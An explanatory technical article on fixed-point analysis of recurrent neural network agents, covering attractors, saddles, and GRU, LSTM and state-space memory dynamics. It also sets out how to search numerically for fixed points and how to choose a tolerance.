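# Fixed-point analysis of recurrent neural network agents

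## Recurrent agents, hidden states and fixed points

Fixed-point analysis is a method for finding out how a recurrent neural network does its task. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The analyst treats the network as a dynamical system, a rule that turns the present state into the next one, and searches for fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged. The network's behaviour near these points often explains how long it can store something and what input will overwrite it. The method also works on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

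### Why an agent needs memory

An agent rarely observes everything relevant to its next action. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step, the agent's action changes the state of the world and may bring a reward, and the agent then receives an observation that reveals only part of the new state. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use the game Battleship as an example in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. In one version, the agent fires at a square of a grid and observes only whether that shot hit. Two positions that call for different shots can produce the same observation, so an agent that acts only on the latest observation has no way to avoid squares it has already tried.

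In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, Bakker trained recurrent agents on a T-maze, a simpler case and a common test of memory. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a three-digit code, 011 or 110, shows whether the goal is north or south of the junction at the far end. Every corridor square gives the code 101 and the junction gives 010, wherever the goal is, so the agent has to remember one bit of information until it reaches the junction. It receives a reward of 4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong one.

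One remedy is to let the agent act on a window of its most recent observations. This fails when the corridor is longer than the window, because the sign is no longer in the window when the agent needs it. A recurrent agent avoids the problem by keeping a running summary of its observations. Bakker's agent used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network whose gates control what enters and leaves its memory cells. It learned the task in all ten training runs for corridors of up to 50 squares.

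### How a recurrent policy carries the past

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. In a recurrent policy the rule has two parts. The update map f combines the current hidden state h with the current input x to give the next hidden state:

h' = f(h, x)

The readout then turns the hidden state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. The input x usually contains the latest observation and sometimes the previous action as well. Training adjusts the weights inside f and the readout, and afterwards the weights stay put while h changes from step to step. Whatever the agent retains from earlier in the episode has to be in h. (For an LSTM, h includes the contents of the memory cells.)

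In theory, such a memory should ideally hold the belief state, which is the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that acts on the belief state can do as well as one that keeps its whole history. Exact beliefs usually take too much computation, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so agents learn some summary of their own. What that summary contains is an open question. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that the hidden state needs to hold only the part of the belief on which the best action depends, namely how the value of the situation would change if the state of the world changed slightly. Yet when they trained agents on reward alone, most hidden states did not encode this quantity beyond what a linear readout could already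 recover from the state of the environment. Finding out what a particular trained agent's memory holds therefore requires examining that agent.

Fixed-point analysis looks for states that the update map leaves unchanged, so it needs a state of fixed size. Transformer agents have no such state. They are not recurrent, as Tao and colleagues point out, and they store past inputs in a context that grows with each step until it fills the context window.

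### Fixed points and stability

If the input x is the same at every step, the next hidden state depends only on the current one. A fixed point for that input is a hidden state h* that the update map f leaves unchanged, so h* = f(h*, x). Changing the constant input usually moves the fixed points and may change how many there are.

A fixed point is stable if the state returns to it after a small push in any direction. Stable fixed points are the simplest kind of attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction. A fixed point is unstable if some small pushes grow. A saddle point is an unstable fixed point that the state moves towards along some directions and away from along others. Saddles tend to lie on the borders between basins. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) describes how a saddle with a single unstable direction can draw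 in states from a large region and then send them to one of two attractors, depending on which side they leave by.

The Jacobian J is used to classify a fixed point. For a network of n units, it is an n-by-n table of slopes, each giving the change in one unit at the next step per small change in one unit now. Near a fixed point, multiplying a small deviation by J gives approximately the deviation one step later. Along an eigenvector of J, this multiplication only scales the deviation by the eigenvalue λ, and a negative λ also flips its sign. The point is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude, and a saddle if some are smaller and some larger (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*). Complex eigenvalues add rotation, but the same magnitude test applies. In continuous time, as in *Linear Analysis of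 RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020), the equation gives the state's rate of change rather than the next state, so the test uses the sign of the slope instead.

Trained networks often also have slow points, where the state changes very little per step but does not stop. We can expect them because a network does not need to hold its state forever, as a true fixed point would. Training only exposes it to episodes of finite length, as *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) observes, and a memory that drifts noticeably only after a million steps is good enough for an episode of a hundred.

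### A memory made of one unit

A single unit is enough to show all of this except the saddle, which needs at least two dimensions. Take an agent in a T-maze whose hidden state is one number, with the update

h' = tanh(2h + x)

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose a positive input is the cue for "right", a negative input is the cue for "left", and the input is zero in the corridor. The agent turns right at the junction if h is above zero and left if it is below.

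In the corridor x = 0, so a fixed point satisfies h = tanh(2h). The solutions are 0, +0.9575 and −0.9575. With only one unit, the Jacobian is a single slope, equal to 2(1 − h²) at a fixed point. At h = 0 the slope is 2, so small deviations double at each step and the point is unstable. At ±0.9575 the slope is 0.166, so small deviations shrink by about five sixths at each step and both points are stable. These two stable points are the agent's memories, and the unstable point at 0 is the boundary between their basins.

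If the agent starts at h = 0 and receives a cue of +1 for one step, its state jumps to tanh(1) = 0.76. In the corridor, the state climbs to 0.91, then 0.95, and approaches 0.9575, where it stays however long the corridor is. A cue of only +0.1 leads to the same value a few steps later, because the doubling near zero amplifies it. The unit therefore stores the cue's direction but not its strength.

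Overwriting the memory is harder. Suppose the state sits at +0.9575 and an input of −1 arrives. While it lasts, the state goes to 0.72, then 0.42, then −0.16. Only on the third step does it cross zero into the other basin. If the input stops sooner, the old memory recovers:

| Input of −1 lasts for | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
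| 2 steps | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 3 steps | 0.72 | 0.42 | −0.16 | −0.31 | −0.55 | −0.80 |

A weaker input may never switch the state, however long it lasts. With x held at −0.5, the upper fixed point moves down from 0.9575 to about 0.80, and the state settles there. When the input ends, the state returns to 0.9575. A held input switches the state only if it removes the upper fixed point. As x becomes more negative, that point moves down and the unstable one moves up, until they meet and vanish. They meet where the slope is exactly 1, which gives 2(1 − h²) = 1, or h = 0.707. Substituting this into the fixed-point equation gives x = −0.533. By symmetry, any constant input stronger than about 0.533 in either direction leaves the unit with one attractor instead of two. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation.

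A slow point appears just past that threshold. With x held at −0.55, no fixed point exists near 0.7, but the state moves through that region at less than 0.01 per step and takes 26 steps to cross zero. A search for only exact fixed points would miss this slow point, which determines how long the memory lasts.

*A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) introduces a recurrent cell with two stable states, an idea taken from biological neurons. The cell did much better than standard recurrent networks on sequences that require very long memory.

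### The flip-flop network

The weights of a trained network with hundreds of units are not chosen by hand, and its curve can't be plotted. Sussillo and Barak showed that the same analysis still works there, in a 2013 paper in *Neural Computation* that gave the method its present form. They were motivated by the problem that training specifies what a network should do but not how. Their procedure searches numerically for fixed and slow points, including saddles. Saddles are hard to find otherwise, because running a network forwards leads only to its attractors and running it backwards leads only to points that repel in every direction.

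Their best-known example is a three-bit flip-flop, a network with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output has to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to do this and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. When the researchers started the network slightly to either side of a saddle, its state moved to one of the two neighbouring memories.

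Sussillo and Barak tested whether the network uses the saddles when it switches, which their position between the memories does not prove. They took one switch, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and raised the size of the input pulse in small increments from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the network's path passed closer to the saddle, and at a certain pulse size the network switched to the new memory. The saddle has the same role here as the unstable point at zero in the one-unit agent. Nobody designed this arrangement, and it is less tidy than a designed one, with more than one saddle between some pairs of memories.

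The paper also analyzes two other networks. The first had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency there was an unstable fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, present only under that input, and its eigenvalues closely predicted the frequency. The second network had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required storing two continuous values instead of a few fixed alternatives. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that contained only two exact fixed points. Drift along the sheet was negligible over a normal trial of about 30 seconds. A line attractor is the one-dimensional version of such a sheet, a line of fixed or very slow points that can store a single continuous value.

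Sussillo and Barak deliberately kept their tasks simple and left open whether the technique would help with harder ones. None of their networks was an agent, because the inputs were scripted and the outputs did not affect later inputs.

### What behaviour leaves open

A second agent, with the update h' = tanh(0.9h + x), behaves identically to the one-unit agent when both receive a cue of +1 and travel down a corridor of ten squares. Its state falls to 0.17 by the junction but is still positive, so it turns right, as the first agent does. The two agents have different fixed points, however. The second has only one, at zero, and it is stable, so the agent's state decays toward zero after any cue. After a hundred squares the state is about 0.00001, and a tiny disturbance would decide the turn. An analyst can predict this failure from the fixed points without building the longer maze, and can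 also work out what misleading input would make the first agent turn the wrong way.

Unlike a record of behaviour, fixed-point analysis can show how an agent retains information, and hence when that mechanism will fail. Bakker also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart when the meaning of the two controls could be swapped, and showed them which way round the controls were only during the first second. Two of ten agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely. The other eight balanced it for hundreds or thousands of steps before failing, so all ten would have passed a test of a hundred steps.

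There is direct evidence that attractors matter to agents of this kind. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, trained agents on a T-maze of length 200 using gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. At intervals during training, they took hidden states from the agents' own histories, ran the network from each one for 10,000 steps under a constant input, and counted the distinct final states. The count rose with the agents' scores. This is only a correlation, over three runs, but they also intervened by adjusting networks before training so that many attractors were within reach. At this corridor length, the adjusted networks reached the best policy sooner than ordinary ones, except for one LSTM variant.

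The same adjustment did not help with a task in which a network had to classify images from a scrambled stream of pixels, and LSTMs and GRUs did worse with it. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to the task depending more on transient dynamics, the movement of the state before it settles, than on permanent storage. A network with a single attractor can therefore still have a usable memory, as the second one-unit agent does for ten squares. An analyst has to measure how fast the state returns to the attractor to judge how long that memory lasts.

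## Choosing the state and the input to hold fixed

In an agent, an encoder, usually one or more ordinary network layers, turns each observation into the recurrent unit's input x, and the action that the readout picks affects the next observation. A fixed point is defined for one map, so the analyst first has to decide which part of this loop to analyse and what to hold constant. The usual choice is open-loop analysis, which takes the recurrent unit alone and holds its input at a chosen value. Closed-loop analysis lets each action change the next input, so the map includes the environment.

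The state has to include everything the network carries from one step to the next, so for an agent with two recurrent layers it includes the hidden states of both. If the input includes the agent's previous action, which depends on the hidden state h, the analyst can either hold that action constant or compute it from h at every step. These two maps can have different fixed points. If the action is computed from h, the map also jumps wherever the agent's preferred action changes, and has no Jacobian there.

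### Simple networks, GRUs and LSTMs

The simplest recurrent unit has the update

h' = tanh(Wh + Ux + b)

where W and U are tables of weights and b is a list of constants, the biases. A fixed point satisfies h = tanh(Wh + Ux + b). With x constant, Ux + b is constant too, so holding an input has the same effect as changing the biases, as Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) note in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*. At least one fixed point always exists. Tanh keeps every component of h between −1 and 1, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem a continuous map from a box into itself leaves some point where it is.

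Many networks use a leaky version, in which the state moves only a fraction γ of the way to its new value:

h' = (1 − γ)h + γ tanh(Wh + Ux + b)

Setting h' = h makes γ cancel. The leak changes how fast the state moves but not where the fixed points are.

In a GRU, a gate sets this fraction separately for each component of the state, and sets it again at every step:

h' = z·h + (1 − z)·k, with k = tanh(W(r·h) + Ux + b)

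The candidate state k is the value that would replace h. The update gate z, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value stays, and the reset gate r scales the old state before it enters the candidate. Both gates depend on h and x. At a fixed point, subtracting h from both sides of the update equation gives (1 − z)(k − h) = 0, so each component of h must equal its candidate unless its z is 1. In exact arithmetic z never reaches 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to 1 once the gate's input exceeds about 17, and the component then keeps its current value.

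The fixed-point condition therefore does not include the update gate, as *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (2019) shows for a GRU with one component. The gate still has a large effect on how fast the state moves. A component with z = 0.999 that is 0.3 away from its candidate moves only 0.0003 per step. A search that accepts slow points may report this state even though the true fixed point is far away. If the gate and the candidate stay constant, the component covers 63% of the distance in 1,000 steps, so the episode length determines whether the difference between this state and the fixed point matters.

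The reset gate is part of the candidate's formula, so it can change the fixed points. Can and colleagues studied untrained GRUs with random weights. When the recurrent weights had intermediate strength, making the reset gate more sensitive to the state added many unstable fixed points to the single one at zero. The analysis also has to use the agent's exact version of the GRU, because some implementations swap the roles of z and 1 − z, and some apply the reset gate after the recurrent weights instead of before them.

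An LSTM carries two vectors, the cell state c and the output h:

c' = f·c + i·g

h' = o·tanh(c')

By custom, f here is the forget gate and not the update map. The input gate is i, the output gate is o, and g is the candidate. All four depend on h and x. A fixed point satisfies

c = i·g / (1 − f) and h = o·tanh(c)

With f = 0.95, i = 0.05 and g = 1, the cell loses 5% of its content at each step and gains 0.05, which balances at c = 1. Raising f to 0.99 moves the balance to c = 5. Both values are for fixed gates. In a real LSTM the gates depend on h, which depends on c, so a fixed point must satisfy all the equations at once.

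Because the state includes both h and c, an LSTM with 128 cells has a state of 256 numbers and a 256 by 256 Jacobian. An analyst who looks only at h can miss much of the memory. Suppose one cell contains 5 and another 10, and the output gate is open. Their outputs are almost identical, at 0.9999 and 1.0000. If the input gate then closes and the forget gate f stays at 0.95, the value in the first cell drops below 1 after 32 steps and the value in the second after 45.

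### State-space layers have one fixed point

A state-space layer leaves the nonlinear function out of the recurrence:

s' = As + Bx

Nonlinear functions act only on the layer's output, before it reaches the next layer. This lets a computer process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel, which is much of the reason for the design.

With x held constant, a fixed point satisfies s = As + Bx, so s = (I − A)⁻¹Bx, where I is the identity matrix. If every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in magnitude, the inverse exists and the layer has exactly one fixed point, which the state approaches from any starting value. The same is true of a stack of such layers, whatever nonlinear functions lie between them. Once the first layer has settled, it gives the second layer a constant input, so the second layer settles at its own single fixed point, and so on up the stack.

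Two copies of an agent that saw different cues will therefore end up in the same state if the same observation continues for long enough. If the slowest eigenvalue is 0.99, about 37% of the difference between them remains after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. Held-input analysis can find only decaying memory in such an agent. The fixed point doesn't depend on which cue the agent saw, so the useful result is the rates of decay around it.

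De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, state the general rule. Recurrent networks with linear recurrence have one stable state per input, and so do gated networks whose gates ignore the past state, provided every step replaces at least a little of the old content. Mamba, a widely used state-space architecture, fits this description. Its A and B depend on the current input, but not on the state. When the analyst holds the input, both become constant and the argument goes through as before. (Mamba layers also keep the last few inputs for a short convolution, and a held input soon fills that window with identical values.)

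For Mamba the rule can mislead in practice, because the rate of decay depends on the input. A layer can learn to keep nearly all of its state when an uninformative observation arrives. A component that keeps a fraction 0.9999 of its content per step still has about 90% of it after 1,000 steps. The state then never reaches the only exact fixed point during an episode, and the memory is effectively permanent.

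The remaining case is a linear layer with an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The update is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, so if two states are fixed under the same input, every point on the straight line through them is fixed too. An affine layer can therefore have one fixed point or a continuum of them, but never two separate attractors with a boundary between them. If an error moves the state along such a line, the layer does not move it back. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) proves that an affine model that preserves every state it has to distinguish must leave the directions between those states unchanged, so it cannot correct errors along them. These errors build up until they exceed the margin between states. In the paper's experiments, models whose update depends on the state did correct errors and kept track of the state on sequences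 far longer than those used in training.

A state-space model can have a linear or a nonlinear recurrence. *Parallelization of Non-linear State-Space Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2025) presents LrcSSM, whose recurrence is nonlinear. It still runs in parallel because its Jacobian is diagonal, so each component's next value depends on its own current value and not on those of the other components. The one-fixed-point argument does not cover this model, so an analyst would have to search for its fixed points as with a GRU.

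De Geeter and colleagues also built a parallel unit with two stable states. If the input is stronger than a threshold, the state takes the sign of the input. Otherwise, the state does not change. They compared it with a linear unit on a task where the input is +1 or −1 followed by zeros, and the unit must output the first value at the end. The linear unit's state faded, while the bistable unit's state did not change. However, *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs* (Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bistable unit performed worse than other parallel networks on complex tasks.

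### Zero observation and zero input

The input x is what reaches the recurrent unit after the encoder. Encoder layers usually have biases, so an all-zero observation rarely gives x = 0.

In the one-unit agent, with the update h' = tanh(2h + x), the choice of x can change the number of stable fixed points. Suppose an encoder turns the blank corridor into x = −0.6. An analyst who sets x to zero finds two stable fixed points. But an input of −0.6 removes the upper one, so in the real corridor the agent has a single fixed point near −0.99, and a state storing "right" crosses zero on the twelfth step. The analyst can avoid this mistake by choosing an observation, running it through the encoder and holding the resulting x fixed.

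Some agents never receive x = 0, or can receive it only at the start of an episode. The encoder cannot output zero if its last layer rescales every output to the same length. If x includes the previous action as a one-hot vector, x can be zero only before the agent has taken its first action.

### Comparing the inputs an analyst can hold

| Input held constant | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
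| Zero at the recurrent unit | The dynamics that come from the weights and biases alone | Behaviour under real observations, if none of them gives x = 0 |
| The average observation | One summary of typical conditions | Differences between observations |
| The "nothing happened" observation | What the agent retains while it waits | How a cue enters the memory |
| The average of all possible previous actions | What the state settles to without a push in one direction | The effect of any real series of actions |
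| Every input condition in turn | Which inputs move, create or remove fixed points | Effects of inputs too brief for the state to settle |

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) held the input at zero, which corresponds to no word. Their main network was a GRU that read reviews word by word and judged whether they were positive or negative. Its fixed points under zero input formed an approximate line attractor, and positive and negative words moved the state along the line. The network also used word order, since its accuracy fell by about 4% when the researchers shuffled the words, but the fixed points do not show most of this effect. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line. The state takes 5 to 10 steps to return, and until then the network responds differently to the words that follow.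 Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found this by measuring how each word changed the network's sensitivity to its next input.

The average observation is a reasonable input to hold fixed only when the observations are similar. In Bakker's T-maze, the two cues, 011 and 110, average to (0.5, 1, 0.5), which the agent never sees. Over an episode with one cue, 49 corridor squares and one junction, the average is about (0.97, 0.04, 0.97). This is close to the corridor code, 101, only because the corridor takes up most of the episode, so the analyst might as well use 101 itself. Since the encoder is usually nonlinear, encoding the average observation gives a different x from averaging the encoded observations.

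For a memory task, the best single input to hold fixed is probably the "nothing happened" observation, such as the corridor code in the T-maze. The agent has to keep its memory while receiving this observation for long stretches. An agent that is always moving may have no such observation.

*Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* studies an agent that crosses a square arena and receives its own last move as an input. The researchers held that input at the average of the four possible moves and let the state partly settle. In the network that had learned to encode position, the states began to lose information about the agent's location after about 25 steps. The researchers took this as a sign that further settling led to irrelevant fixed points.

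The effect of the average input can differ from the average effect of the individual inputs. Suppose the one-unit agent receives +1 or −1 at each step with equal probability. The average input is zero, and under zero input the agent has two permanent memories. Under the actual inputs, however, any three −1s in a row carry the state from the upper memory across zero, and the first such run is completed after 14 steps on average. Holding the input at its average is therefore safest when each individual input is weak compared with the pull of the attractors.

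Analyzing every input in turn takes the most work and gives the fullest picture. De Geeter and colleagues do this for a one-component unit much like the one-unit agent, and plot its fixed points against the held input. The unit has two stable states at inputs of ±0.5 and only one at ±1.5. Such a plot shows which inputs leave a memory intact and which will overwrite it if they last. The possible inputs to an agent that receives camera images can't all be listed, so the analyst has to pick a sample.

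### How fixed points move when the input changes

The most detailed study of this kind is *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024). The researchers trained networks on up to 15 short tasks from neuroscience, using the correct outputs rather than rewards. Each network received 20 inputs. One signalled whether to wait or respond, four described the strength of two stimuli and their directions on a circle, and 15 indicated the current task. Apart from noise, the inputs changed only between periods of a trial, so the researchers could treat each period as a separate system with its own fixed points.

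In the task MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, stores it after the stimulus disappears, and reports it when the signal to wait turns off. The inputs are the same before the stimulus and during the memory period, so the fixed points are too. A network trained on this task alone had one fixed point in the centre and a ring of them around it, which is a line attractor closed into a circle. Before the stimulus, the state rested at the central point. The stimulus pushed it outwards, and afterwards it settled on the ring at a place that depended on the direction. The state settled at different fixed points in the two periods because it started from different places, so a list of fixed points is of limited use without the agent's actual trajectories.

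When the signal to wait turned off, the fixed points again formed a ring, but oriented so that the output weights could read it. To find out whether this was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from its memory value to its response value in steps of 5%, and found a ring of fixed points at every step. They concluded that a single ring attractor stores the direction and then rotates to produce the response.

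Driscoll and colleagues used the same method to compare tasks. MemoryAnti is like MemoryPro except that the network has to respond in the opposite direction. In a network trained on both, gradually changing the task input during the stimulus moved an unstable fixed point that lay between two stable ones. The state went to one side of the unstable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti, and after that both tasks used the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues call a reusable piece of dynamics like this a dynamical motif. A network trained on all 15 tasks also had other kinds of motifs. For example, two tasks that required only the category of a stimulus shared a pair of point attractors, which stored the category but not the exact direction.

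Other pairs of tasks did not share a relevant fixed point. DelayAnti, for example, requires a response opposite to the stimulus after a delay, and ReactPro requires an immediate response towards it. As the researchers changed one task input into the other, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location and its stability changed, which indicates a bifurcation. The researchers had to judge which fixed point was relevant. The network could have hundreds of others that belonged to other periods, so they usually followed only the one closest to the state at the end of the period. The others did not interfere because the state stayed away from them.

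Two experiments support the idea that tasks reuse motifs. In one, Driscoll and colleagues silenced a group of units that was most active during delayed responses, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In the other, they trained networks on some tasks, froze all the weights, and then taught them MemoryAnti by adjusting only the new task's input weights. Networks first trained on just DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which between them contain the necessary motifs, learned it about as quickly and as well as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained to respond in the opposite direction were much slower. Much larger networks trained without noise also shared motifs, so the sharing was not simply a result of having too few units.

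The method suits these tasks better than it suits most agents. An agent's observations often change at every step, partly because of its own actions, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that fixed points may not capture the dynamics well when inputs change continuously. In their interpolation results, a smooth path of fixed points is good evidence that two conditions share a motif, but a break in the path is weaker evidence that they do not, because another route between the same two inputs might have no break.

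An extension of the one-unit agent shows such a case. The agent's only fixed point is near −0.995 when x is held at −1, and near +0.995 when x is held at +1. If the analyst raises x steadily from −1 to +1, the lower fixed point vanishes at 0.533 and the state jumps, so the two points look unrelated. Adding a reset gate r, controlled by a second input, changes the update to h' = tanh(2rh + x). At r = 0.25 the unit has only one fixed point for any x. The analyst can therefore lower r from 1 to 0.25, raise x from −1 to +1, and then return r to 1. Along this route, the unit's only fixed point moves smoothly from near −0.995 to near +0.995 without a bifurcation.

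## Finding the fixed points numerically

Once an analyst has chosen a map and an input to hold, the fixed points are the solutions of h = f(h, x). With one unit, a plot of f(h, x) − h against h shows all of them. With hundreds of units no such plot is possible, and the equation rarely has a solution in closed form, so the analyst has to search. The standard search minimises

q(h) = ½‖f(h, x) − h‖²

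The displacement f(h, x) − h is the change in the state over one step, and the double bars denote its length. Since q is half the square of this length, it is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak compare q to kinetic energy because it is half the square of a speed. It depends only on how far the state moves, not on whether it is approaching or leaving a fixed point, so minimising q can find saddles as well as attractors. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of neural computation, still gives minimising q as the way to locate candidate fixed points.

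### The standard procedure

1. Run the trained agent in its environment and record its hidden states over many episodes. Pick several hundred or several thousand of these states at random as starting points.
2. Freeze the weights, hold x at the chosen value, and reduce q from each starting point by gradient descent. Only h changes.
3. Discard every result whose q is above a tolerance.
4. Merge results that lie within a small distance of each other.
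5. Discard results that are far from every state the agent visits.
6. Repeat with new starting points until no new fixed points appear.

The starting points come from real episodes because the space of possible states is too large to cover. Trying even two values for each of 100 units would take about 10³⁰ starts. Starting from visited states also makes the search more likely to find fixed points that can affect behaviour. The sample needs to be varied because saddles lie between memories, and a search that starts only from states in which the agent is holding a memory will mostly return attractors. For the three-bit flip-flop, Sussillo and Barak drew 600 starting points from trajectories that covered every one-bit switch between memories. For a T-maze agent, the sample should include the steps on which a cue arrives and some episodes in which a second cue contradicts the first.

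Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used 10,000 starting points for their sentiment network. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used only six for each of the two rhythms it studied, consisting of the average state and five slightly perturbed copies. Searching from six points so close together can confirm a fixed point near the average state, but it can't rule out others.

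Gradient descent converges most slowly along the directions in which the network's memory lasts longest. Near a fixed point, the curvature of q along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is roughly (1 − λ)². This is 1 for λ = 0 and 0.0001 for λ = 0.99, so descent is about 10,000 times slower along the second direction. Sussillo and Barak used a Gauss-Newton method, which estimates the curvature from the Jacobian and takes longer steps where q is flat. The rhythm study used L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients.

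*Dynamical system analysis for RNN*, a tutorial for the software library BrainPy, shows what can happen without such a correction. It trains a 64-unit network on a simple decision task, then searches for fixed points from 2,200 visited states using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. After 10,000 steps, the average loss was still falling by almost 4% every 200 steps, and only 157 of the 2,200 results met the tolerance. Many of the other 93% of descents had probably not finished, so they are not evidence that fixed points are rare.

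The tutorial merges points closer than 0.03, which reduced the 157 results to 69, and a filter for outliers removed three more. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, use a much stricter rule, linking two points if all their coordinates agree to within about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and keeping one point from each linked group. For isolated fixed points, any merging distance larger than the numerical error and smaller than the true spacing gives the same count. On a line attractor, the count depends on the merging distance and the number of starts, so it is not meaningful by itself. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found about 500 approximate fixed points in each type of network, which are samples along a line rather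 than separate memories.

The outlier filter in step 5 exists because training shapes the network only around the states it visits. Elsewhere, the network may have fixed points that never influence an episode. But a strict filter can remove important fixed points. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, the fixed points that explained the oscillations lay in the middle of each loop, far from any state on it.

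Step 6 needs a stopping rule, which can be based on the results so far. If 20 of 1,000 accepted results each landed on a point that no other result reached, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next accepted result will land on a new point is about 2%. This estimate covers only the fixed points that the current way of choosing starts can reach, so an analyst should also try a different source of starts, such as visited states with added noise.

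### Minima that are not fixed points

Gradient descent stops wherever q is flat in every direction. The gradient of q is

∇q = (J − I)ᵀ(f(h, x) − h)

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. At a fixed point the displacement is zero, so the gradient is too. But the gradient can also vanish while the state is still moving, if the displacement lies in a direction that (J − I)ᵀ maps to zero. This requires J to have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. It does not require anything of the other eigenvalues, which is why Sussillo and Barak expect most false minima in large networks to be of this kind. The alternative, in which J − I is zero in every entry, is much less likely.

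The one-unit agent, h' = tanh(2h + x), has a false minimum when x is −0.55, just past the value at which its upper memory vanishes. Its only fixed point is at h = −0.987, but q also has a local minimum of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ at h = 0.716, where the slope of the update is exactly 1 and the state moves 0.0086 per step. Descents that start above h = −0.166 end at this false minimum, and those that start lower reach the true fixed point. For example, a descent from h = 0.3 moves up to 0.716, although the network itself would move the state down.

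An analyst who started only from episodes in which the agent had stored "right" would get 0.716 every time, so agreement between starts does not prove that the result is a fixed point. A better test is to keep minimising q. Near an ordinary fixed point, q continues to fall until rounding error stops it, but here it levels off at 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ however long the descent runs.

Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost, because it can remain after a fixed point has disappeared. They give a two-dimensional example with no fixed points, in which the ghost draws trajectories from a wide area into one channel and slows them there.

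### Choosing a tolerance

Whether the analyst finds the ghost at 0.716 depends on the tolerance. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts it and one of 10⁻⁸ rejects it. Published tolerances cover a far wider range than this:

| Analysis | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| BrainPy tutorial | 10⁻⁴ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 10⁻⁸ |
| *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* | 10⁻¹⁰ |
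| Sussillo and Barak, flip-flop | 10⁻³⁰ |

These numbers are not directly comparable, because the definitions of q differ. Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide the squared length by the number of units instead of by two. For a network of 256 units, their 10⁻⁸ corresponds to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ in the formula used here. q also depends on the size of the time step. If two networks have the same fixed points and are in the same state, a leaky one that moves a tenth of the way to its new value at each step has a q 100 times smaller than one that moves all the way.

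Rounding error limits how small a tolerance on q is useful. In the 32-bit format that most agents use, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a single unit that is off by one rounding step adds about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to q. *JEDI* (2026), which fits models to neural recordings, used a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on the MemoryPro task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. An analyst who wants the stricter tolerance should first convert the network to 64-bit arithmetic.

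Katz and Reggia derive their tolerance from rounding error instead of choosing it arbitrarily. For each state, they calculate the largest displacement that rounding alone could produce at a true fixed point. If the computed displacement is larger in any coordinate, the state is certainly not fixed. A state that passes the test may still not be a fixed point. The test would reject the ghost, since 0.0086 is far larger than any rounding error.

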